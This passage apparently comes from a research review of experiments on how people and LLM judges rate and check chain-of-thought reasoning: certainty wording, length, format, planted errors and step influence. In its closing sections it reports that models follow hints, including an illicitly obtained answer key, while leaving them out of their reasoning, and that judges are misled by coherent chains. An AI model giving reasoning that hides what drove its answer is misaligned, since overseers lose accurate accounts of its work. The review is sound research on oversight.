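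The two experiments may have found opposite effects on accuracy because their readers differed in how well they could do without help. On the LSAT problems, people who saw only answers scored 6.18, well above the chatbot's 5, so they were often right to overrule it. When they were, a long trace that drew them towards the chatbot's answer could only lower their scores. Palod and colleagues recruited people who couldn't solve most of the exam questions and who did little better than guessing when they saw no reasoning. These people had almost no independent judgment to lose, and a trace could at least give them some clues. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by varying readers' ability and trace length together.

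Zhang and colleagues compared four reasoning paths, and those of medium length got the highest credibility ratings. But the paths also differed in content and accuracy. To find out whether length caused the pattern, researchers would have to shorten and lengthen the same chain without changing its argument.

### One sentence of certainty

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied how certain a model's reasoning sounded by adding one sentence to the end. The sentence expressed either confidence ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question") or hesitation. A third version had no added sentence.

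The experiment also independently varied whether the reasoning was sound or flawed and whether it appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or when the reader pressed a button. Each of the 68 participants saw all six combinations of certainty and soundness in one of the three formats.

The questions were simple and factual, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning for that question was that Miami is in California, that it is on the Atlantic, and that it is therefore not on the West Coast. Both versions gave the same answer.

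| Measure | Confident sentence | No sentence | Hesitant sentence | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information, 1 to 5 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Trust in the model, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.87 | 3.64 |
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% | 94% | 86% |
| Confidence in own decision, 1 to 7 | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 | 5.77 | 5.47 |

On every measure, swapping the hesitant sentence for the confident one made a bigger difference than replacing flawed reasoning with sound reasoning. The researchers attached each sentence to good and bad reasoning equally often, so it gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound. If the flaws had been more glaring, the quality of the reasoning might have mattered more than the sentence. The averages treat each factor separately, so they don't show whether a confident sentence hides a flaw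 or makes it more jarring.

Presentation format made no significant difference. With only 22 or 23 people per format, though, the experiment could reliably detect only a large one.

Accepting the answer about Miami was the right decision even though the argument for it was bad, so the high acceptance of answers with flawed reasoning isn't a sign of gullibility. Sun and colleagues also write that incorrect reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but the experiment had no group without reasoning. Readers in the button group could leave the reasoning hidden, but they chose whether to see it rather than being assigned to a condition without it.

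Steyvers and colleagues also found that certainty had a strong effect. People gave higher probabilities to answers that began "I am sure" than to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest to those that began "I am not sure", with Bayes factors above 100 at every step for all three models. The models wrote a whole explanation in each tone, so the content changed along with the wording. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long, unsure version suggested that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together, even though the model's answer was right. Adding a single sentence, as Sun and colleagues did, therefore tests tone more cleanly, though the rewritten explanations are closer to what a hesitant model might write.

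### How computed confidence could reach a reader

Readers can see how certain a chain sounds, but they normally never see computed confidence, such as the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A chain can end with "I feel very certain" when that probability is 0.4, or hedge throughout when it is 0.95. If two models wrote the same chain but assigned different probabilities to the answer, a reader would have no reason to rate the two copies differently. The strong effect of a confident sentence on ratings is therefore not evidence that selecting chains by computed confidence would produce higher ratings.

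For computed confidence to reach readers through the wording, three links have to hold:

1. The computed figure has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.
2. The wording has to follow the computed figure.
3. Readers have to notice the wording and adjust their belief to match.

In a simple linear model where each quantity affects only the next, the correlation between the first and last is the product of the correlations at each step, so one weak step makes the overall correlation weak. If the steps from correctness to readers' belief had correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the overall correlation would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

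Evidence from Steyvers and colleagues suggests that the second link is the weak one. For multiple-choice questions, they took computed confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". Computed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.75 to 0.78), and people responded to wording in the expected direction. But when people read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUROC was only about 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they believed the answers far more often than they should have.

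The researchers then simulated a fix in which the wording of each explanation matched the computed confidence. They set two cut-offs, so that low confidence was matched with "not sure", middling confidence with "somewhat sure" and high confidence with "sure". From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those from readers who had happened to see the matching version. If the computed confidence was 0.3, for instance, they kept the ratings from people who saw "I am not sure" and dropped the rest. In the remaining ratings, people's belief in the answers was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read ordinary explanations.

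No reader used a system that worked this way. People who did might learn that its wording was reliable and trust it more, or they might stop noticing the wording. The method also needs a usable number, which a model's stated confidence won't always provide. In Jeripity Venkata's test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the top rating, so wording based on that rating would hardly vary.

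Better-matched wording also did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up, ask an expert or decline to act on it, but these participants had to pick an option using only their own knowledge.

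### How much does easy reading explain?

Psychologists have found that text seems truer when it feels easy to take in, a quality they call processing fluency. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in either black or yellow letters on a white background. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not the statements were true.

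According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the usual explanation is that people learn from experience that easily processed information tends to be true, and apply this rule even when the ease comes from a clear font or from having heard a claim before. Feelings may also play a part. *Make It Short and Easy* reports that ease of processing produces positive feelings and greater liking, and *Is it all about the feeling?* cites measurements showing that people's smiling muscles became more active after they read sets of words that fitted together.

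Fernandes and colleagues use fluency to explain why people overestimated their scores. They divided the effect of the traces into a part through trust, a part through hedonic appeal, and a remainder. The part through trust was not statistically significant, but the part through appeal was, and so was the remainder for full traces. They interpret the part through appeal as people enjoying smooth reasoning and mistaking that enjoyment for their own competence.

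The path is small, at about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly a seventh of a problem. For full traces, it accounts for around a fifth of the extra overestimate. Hedonic appeal is an odd stand-in for ease of reading, since it measures interest, excitement and novelty. The same questionnaire had a scale for clarity and ease of use, which would have been a closer match, but the analysis did not include it. People also rated the chatbot after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

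Fluency also fits the other results poorly. A nine-word sentence is easier to read than a 100-word explanation, yet people believed the explanation more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people treat length itself as a sign of quality, which is a different shortcut from fluency. The fluency account could still hold if an explanation makes the answer easier to understand, even if it takes longer to read. That is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute unless someone measures both ease of reading and ease of understanding.

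In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, short outputs misled people most often, as expected if people trust text that is easier to read, but long outputs misled them nearly as often. The confident and hesitant sentences that Sun and colleagues used are about equally easy to read, so the most likely reason for their different effects is that people believed what the model said about how sure it was. The flawed reasoning in that experiment was probably harder to read, but readers may have trusted it less because they spotted the mistake.

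*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) claims to confirm a "fluency trap". When 81 people judged AI-generated text without any cues about its sources, they gave fluent falsehoods an average of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). People evidently struggled to tell the two apart. But the comparison varied whether the text was true, not how easy it was to read, so it can't show that fluency fooled them.

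Fernandes and colleagues propose a better test, which is to vary fluency while keeping length fixed. A first version could use Reber and Schwarz's method, showing half the readers a chain in black letters and the other half the same chain in yellow. The words, length and expressed certainty would then be identical for both groups.

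## Whether clear and credible chains help readers catch errors

Ratings of clarity and credibility are more useful if readers also judge highly rated chains more accurately. To test this, researchers plant a mistake in a chain, or keep one the model made, and count how many readers catch it. They also need to count false alarms, where a reader reports an error in a sound chain, because a reader who distrusted every chain would catch every mistake.

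### One planted error in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 university students to check reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats:

- a direct answer, with no instruction to reason
- a plain chain, prompted with "let's think step by step"
- self-consistency, which shows reasoning from repeated attempts and a score for how far they agree
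- Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out
- Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order
- Buffer of Thoughts, which finds a general template for that type of problem and fills it in

For the baker's problem, a Plan-and-Solve chain might start with a plan to find the total and then subtract the sales, while a Least-to-Most chain might start with the question of how many rolls the baker made.

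The 27 problems covered grade-school maths, questions that need facts from several documents, and logic puzzles. Lim and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5 got right in all six formats, so no format had an advantage in accuracy. The chains were short, averaging fewer than four steps.

Each student worked through three problems and saw each one in all six formats, in random order. On one problem they looked for errors. Some of the six versions contained one wrong calculation or false premise that the researchers had planted, and the rest were sound. On another problem they rated each format from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to understand and how much they would rely on it. At the end, they voted for the format they found most helpful.

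| Format | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding | Would rely on it | Votes, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain chain | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 | 3.88 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 | 3.52 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 | 3.54 | 7 |

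Students located the most errors in plain chains, raised the fewest false alarms about them and rated them easiest to understand. Plan-and-Solve got the most votes, but students who flagged a step in a flawed Plan-and-Solve chain picked the wrong one 43% of the time. They also said that, of all the formats, they would be least inclined to double-check Plan-and-Solve.

A developer who chose the format with the most votes, Plan-and-Solve, would have picked one of the worst for finding errors. But it beat the plain chain by only two votes, and five students saw no difference between the formats. The vote shows that overall preference didn't distinguish a good format from a poor one, but it doesn't show that people prefer poor formats.

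Students' answers to a narrower question matched their performance better. When the researchers asked which format made it easiest to identify where the reasoning went wrong, Least-to-Most got 13 votes and the plain chain got 10. Those were the two formats in which students located the most errors. The students seem not to have noticed that Least-to-Most also had the highest rate of false alarms.

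### Noticing an error and finding it

The 95.5% for plain chains leaves out students who missed the error entirely. With every flawed chain included, students located the error in 21 of 24 plain chains (88%) and 12 of 24 Plan-and-Solve chains (50%). The order of the six formats stays the same.

Students noticed an error about equally often in every format, from 92% of the time for plain chains to 96% for the highest format. The formats differed in whether students could identify the faulty step. With Plan-and-Solve, a false premise might appear in both the plan and its execution, which would make it harder to tell where the error began. None of the 12 students who found the faulty step in a Plan-and-Solve chain identified the type of error correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chains.

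Students' high rate of noticing errors may not reflect careful reading. They saw six versions of the same problem, so they could have noticed that a flawed chain disagreed with a sound one they had just read, without checking the steps. People who see a single chain from a chatbot can't make this comparison.

The percentages are based on small numbers. False alarms were 2 out of 26 for plain chains and 5 out of 26 for Plan-and-Solve, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.42 on an exact test). The difference in locating errors is more convincing, with a p-value of about 0.01 when every flawed chain is counted. However, the researchers altered only six chains in each of these two formats, so one or two hard-to-locate errors could account for much of the gap, and the test does not account for this.

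### How well the ratings tracked performance

The table below gives Spearman correlations across the six formats, from a separate calculation on the figures above. Positive numbers mean better-rated formats had better results.

| Rating | Errors located | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Would rely on it | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Votes for most helpful | 0.06 | −0.44 |

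Ease of understanding, which is close to clarity, was partly related to readers' performance, while reliance, which is closer to credibility, was barely related to it. Readers' votes for their favorite format were unrelated to how well they located errors, and tended to go to formats with more false alarms. If these patterns are real, researchers would learn more by asking readers how easy a chain was to follow than by asking which format they liked best.

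Six formats are too few to establish that the patterns are real. Two unrelated rankings of six items will have a correlation of 0.49 or stronger, in either direction, about 36% of the time, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The 0.49 also depends heavily on the plain chain, which came first on both measures. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.10. Least-to-Most is the clearest exception to the trend, since students found it hard to understand but good for locating errors.

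The students also rated ease of understanding on one problem and looked for errors on another. The correlations therefore compare formats and don't show whether readers are good at finding errors in a particular chain they find clear.

### Arguments for and against the answer

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers to engineering entrance exam problems. Three groups saw no reasoning, a summary or a full trace. Two more groups read explanations that a second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the answer was produced. One of these groups read only arguments that the answer was right. The other read up to 250 words on why it might be right and up to 250 words on why it might be wrong.

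| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

One-sided explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. An earlier experiment with news headlines and trivia had a consistent result, given in the paper's title: *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

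Palod and colleagues also conclude that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their table doesn't support so strong a claim. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was as large with full traces as with two-sided explanations. Summaries also moved both acceptance rates in the right direction, though by less. Two-sided explanations stand out because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them, while overall acceptance was 57.3%, the same as with no explanation, compared with 64.5% for traces and 66.0% for one-sided explanations. This advantage would matter most when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

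Even this advantage is uncertain. The share of wrong answers that readers accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, a difference of seven judgments out of 96. A difference that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time.

One of the problems suggests how two-sided explanations might work. The model correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case for the answer goes through the calculation. The solution has no mistakes, so the case against it lists ones that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part, which would give π²/4 + 2. When the answer is wrong, the case against it could name a real mistake, and an attentive reader might notice the difference. But a reader who can't follow the calculus could find the hypothetical objections just as worrying as real ones.

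Palod and colleagues also split the results by how well people thought they knew each problem. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with no reasoning and 63.6% with a full trace. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, it was 46.7% with no reasoning and 58.9% with a trace. This fits the idea that traces mainly hurt readers who could have judged well on their own, though the group who knew the answer immediately is probably small.

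### When readers call a trace helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of one-sided explanations helpful, the highest share, although a different model had written them without access to the original reasoning. Two-sided explanations came second, at 72.4%.

These ratings are especially informative because the same person rated and judged the same text. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they rated the trace as helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. The published percentages imply that the answer was right in 55% of the helpful cases and 44% of the others. Helpfulness ratings were therefore at best a weak sign that an answer was right, but they were closely related to whether readers accepted it.

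People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%). With two-sided explanations, they were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%). Chance alone would produce each of these differences about one time in ten, so the reversal may not be real. People also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

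### Chains designed for readers

If text that people rate highly is also easier for them to check, a format built for readers should improve both ratings and checking. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested such a format. Each step states its goal, the facts it relies on and its result, so readers can check it without remembering the rest. Clicking a step highlights the earlier steps it depends on. Readers can also write a correction at any step, and the model then redoes everything after it.

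Eighty people used either this format or an ordinary chain to check four grade-school maths solutions from Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong.

| Measure | Reader-centred chain | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, 1 to 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, 1 to 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among people who spotted an error | 36% | 60% |

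People rated the reader-centred chains easier to use and more useful, but they scored lower on both measures of checking, though neither difference was statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the effect on correct judgments could plausibly be between a loss of 17 percentage points and a gain of 5. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for problems this simple.

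A smaller share of people also recognised at least one wrong solution with reader-centred chains (13 of 37, or 35%) than with ordinary chains (24 of 43, or 56%). Only the people who recognised an error could go on to correct it. If the type of chain made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The evidence for better ratings is also modest. Schröppel used one-sided tests, which detect only improvements, for the ratings and two-sided tests for checking. On a two-sided test, the difference in usefulness would have a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

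Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits, because the reader-centred outputs were about three times as long as ordinary ones. That is plausible, given the mixed effects of length in other experiments, but the design can't confirm it because structure, length and the clickable interface all changed together. The wrong solutions also contained the model's own mistakes, which may have been easier to spot in one group than in the other.

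### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human raters with LLM judges, whose scores can agree fairly well with people's. That agreement is little help if a persuasive chain misleads the judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked ten models to judge whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 57.8% of the answers when given no reasoning and 88.0% when given the reasoning.

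Stronger judges made some use of the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts on the same questions were correct 63.4% of the time without the reasoning and 76.2% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 75.8% to 84.0%, but partly because it rejected more answers overall, including 44% of the right ones, up from about 9%. All the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the chains, which suggests that better-written reasoning can mislead even a strong judge.

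A judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it catches fewer errors. On grade-school maths, where 94% of the answers were right, showing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%. But with the reasoning, it accepted 99% of all answers, including 87% of the wrong ones, compared with 40% of the wrong ones without it.

Tu and colleagues also edited chains to see what influenced the judges. Adding true but irrelevant facts made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer, and replacing those facts with false ones strengthened the effect. Since the irrelevant facts didn't affect whether the answer was right, the judges were reacting at least partly to how smoothly the chain read.

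### Coherent text and the threshold for acceptance

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 judges that take both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers with no explanation, 29.7% with a plain explanation and 28.6% with a reasoning chain. The share of right answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% with no explanation to 11.7% with a chain.

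A judge could accept more answers because it has become worse at telling right from wrong, or because it has lowered its threshold. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two numbers:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means judges are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accept answers more readily. With the averages above, adding a reasoning chain changes d′ from 0.54 to 0.62 and c from −0.46 to −0.88. Cai and colleagues calculated the figures for each judge and found the same pattern. The chains clearly made the judges more lenient but did not clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

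The researchers also had four people rate a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5 for readability and coherence. Coherence meant that the text read as reasoning for the answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

| Text shown with the answer | Readability | Coherence | Effect on judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning chain for that answer | 4.81 | 4.67 | Much more accepting |
| Chain from a different question | 4.08 | 1.88 | Much less accepting |
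| Generic filler | 3.23 | 1.96 | Slightly less accepting |

The judges' leniency was more closely related to coherence than to readability. A chain from a different question was still fairly readable, but it made the judges much stricter. Text that people would rate as coherent can therefore make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. The human ratings cover only 11 or 12 items of each kind, and the raters agreed less about coherence (0.50 on a chance-corrected scale) than about readability (0.70).

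On average, deliberately persuasive explanations misled judges no more than plain ones did. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, compared with 12.7 for a plain explanation. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be conservative helped some models a lot and others not at all, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowering it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

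### Right answers with broken reasoning

A judge can also fail when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took maths problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answers. They removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a step, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

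Nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but often gave the spoiled solutions full marks. GPT-5 detected a flaw in 51.6% of the spoiled solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, in 83.4%. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The spoiled solution justifies the answer of 20 trucks with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with a valid equation that it didn't contain.

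Sun, Yeo and colleagues argue that the models tend to solve the problem themselves, then approve the reasoning when its answer matches their own. They tested this in open-weight models by replacing the internal activity produced by a right final answer with the activity produced by a wrong one. The verdicts often flipped, which is good evidence that the final answer influences how the models judge the steps.

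In the same study, 195 people detected flaws in 74.5% of spoiled solutions and solved 80.8% of problems. The gap between these two rates was much smaller than for most of the models, but the comparison favours people because they worked only on grade-school problems. The models' results also include competition problems, on which the models graded less accurately.

People were close to chance at noticing a deleted step. The baker's short chain is also missing a step, which a reader may fill in without noticing. Yet Zhang and colleagues' annotators gave the shortest paths low ratings for coherence. Readers may notice gaps more easily when they are asked how the steps connect than when they grade a whole solution that ends with the right answer.

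## Whether a readable chain shows how the answer was produced

A chain that earns top ratings may still have played no part in producing the answer, as when a model has memorised the solution to the baker's problem. To find out which steps mattered, researchers have to run experiments in which they cut the chain short, delete a sentence from it or add a hint to the question, and see what the model does differently.

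### The advantage of a step

Du and colleagues let the model finish a chain 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it. The difference in how often it reaches its original answer is the step's advantage:

advantage = (chance of the final answer after the step) − (chance before it)

An advantage of 0 means the step made no difference, and a negative advantage means it pushed the model away from its final answer. The final answer is the one the model gave, right or wrong, so the measure can also identify the step that led to a mistake.

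In the geometry problem with two similar self-checks, the doubt about the problem's setup had an advantage of 0. The doubt about a point's coordinates led the model to find a wrong sign, which raised the chance of a correct answer from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. Comparing two sets of 50 reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more, and detecting a 10-point change would take almost 400 continuations at each step. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps where the chance stayed level and looked for where it jumped. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 points. When they repeated the selection using half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the selected steps passed the same test on the other half.

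They applied this method to small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 180 maths problems. Consequential steps were rare. In the chains that the smallest model wrote with its thinking mode off, about one step in 55 was consequential.

### Can a reader find the steps that mattered?

Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could identify the consequential steps by reading the chain. Each of these judges received the question, the correct answer, the whole chain and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. They also trained models, called critics, on thousands of measured steps. The judges and critics were all models, so the study provides no direct evidence about people.

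The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a reader flags most of the consequential steps and few others. Random guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect reader would score below 1, because the measured advantages contain sampling error. The researchers estimated the highest realistic score, or noise ceiling, at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict the labels derived from the other half.

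The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped much more on chains that ended in wrong answers, as these results for the critics on new problems show.

| Measure | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for that score | About 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the 0.5% ranked highest | 55–60% | 8–16% |
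| Noise ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

The critics reached about half of the ceiling on chains with wrong answers but only 10% to 20% on chains with right answers. Untrained judges showed the same imbalance. Even among the steps they ranked highest, at most about 19% were consequential in chains with wrong answers, and at most about 15% in chains with right answers.

The results may be better for wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those chains was often the one that stated the answer, as if the model had made it up at the end. A critic can learn to flag that step without understanding the reasoning before it.

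Larger critics did only slightly better than the smallest one, which suggests that the text contains little information about which steps matter. Another kind of reader might still find clues these models missed. But raters judge clarity and coherence from the same text, so their ratings are unlikely to add much to what a critic trained for this task can find.

### A necessary step can have no advantage

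A step with a low advantage may still have helped produce the answer. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model can always evaluate correctly. Each intermediate result may be needed, but none has any advantage, because the model was almost certain to write it anyway.

They also derive a formula for this effect. If p is the chance that the model would write this particular step at this point, then:

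advantage = (1 − p) × (chance after this step − average chance after a different step)

Suppose the model starts the baker's problem with "7 × 12 = 84" 98% of the time and then always reaches 24. The other 2% of the time, it starts with a different step and has only a 10% chance of reaching 24. The advantage of "7 × 12 = 84" is 0.02 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.018, far too small to count as consequential. Yet replacing it with a different step would lower the chance of reaching 24 from 100% to 10%.

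Advantage therefore works best for finding turning points in problems that the model only sometimes solves. For routine problems, it gives little evidence of whether the model used what it wrote. Deleting a step and checking what changes tests this more directly.

### People guess which sentence mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested human readers using deletions from chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 grade-school maths problems. For a given target sentence, they removed one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again with random sampling turned off. If the target's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. A language model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

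Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a chain up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, people also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a background in science or technology.

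Combining people's answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. The majority was right on 42% of these questions according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text. If the figure refers to those 25 questions, 40% must be correct, since it equals 10 out of 25 and no whole number out of 25 gives 42%. Random picks would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time, so this result could be luck.

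One question shows why the test was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Another of the four options restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, and seems the natural choice.

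A reader who picked the restated facts would have identified the sentence that best supports the target. But deleting that sentence changed nothing, because the 60 metres was still in the question. The sentence about breaking the problem down contains no facts, but it affected what the model wrote next.

The test therefore measures whether people can predict how an edit will change the model's next sentence, which is narrower than understanding why the model reached its answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and a chain that mentions the sprint length one sentence later could easily still reach 540 metres. Levy and colleagues conclude that the story people see in a chain differs from the process behind it. Their results support this for the order and wording of sentences, but the study did not test which sentences the answer depended on.

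People's accuracy also differed greatly between models. They were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9% of the time on Qwen3's, and the Qwen3 result is worse than guessing. Readers' intuitions about Qwen3's chains seem to have led them away from the influential sentence. Levy and colleagues did not ask people to rate the chains, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek-R1's were also clearer or more coherent.

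### Hints that the chain leaves out

A chain can also mislead by omission. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing chains with hints to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues could change models' answers without being mentioned in their chains. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so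 readers who trust longer chains more would tend to favor the ones that left it out.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain acknowledged relying on the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

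The type of hint and the scoring method also mattered. The second method in this table first searched for telltale words and used a panel of three language models only if it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
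| The grading system's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is especially large for the professor's opinion. Nearly every chain contained words that the search counted as an acknowledgment, but Claude classified only about half of the chains as relying on the professor to reach the answer. A chain can mention the professor and then give a separate argument for the same answer, even though the professor's opinion changed the answer. Readers of such a chain would know about the hint but could easily underestimate its influence.

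Differences between studies are therefore hard to interpret. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition. Comparisons within his study are safer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B (68.3% against 56.3%). Newer closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still follow some wrong hints, but outsiders see only summaries of their reasoning, and a summary could leave out a hint that the raw chain mentioned.

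Length did not predict faithfulness across Young's models. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest chains, with a median of 951 tokens, and acknowledged 84.9% of hints. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9%. These figures are averages for whole models, so they don't rule out Chen's pattern, in which a single model's unfaithful chains are longer than its faithful ones.

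Readers who see only the final response are less likely to learn about the hint. A cruder word search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of chains and 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some final responses may have been too brief to explain anything, but people who read only those responses still couldn't learn about the hint.

Du and colleagues ran a related test on the smallest Qwen3 model, using 100 posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had clearly decided that each poster was. When the prompt added that an expert disagreed, the share of responses that said the poster was not in the wrong rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of chains with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The chains stayed nearly the same length, and the model still weighed the arguments on each side,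 but this weighing now rarely changed the likely verdict.

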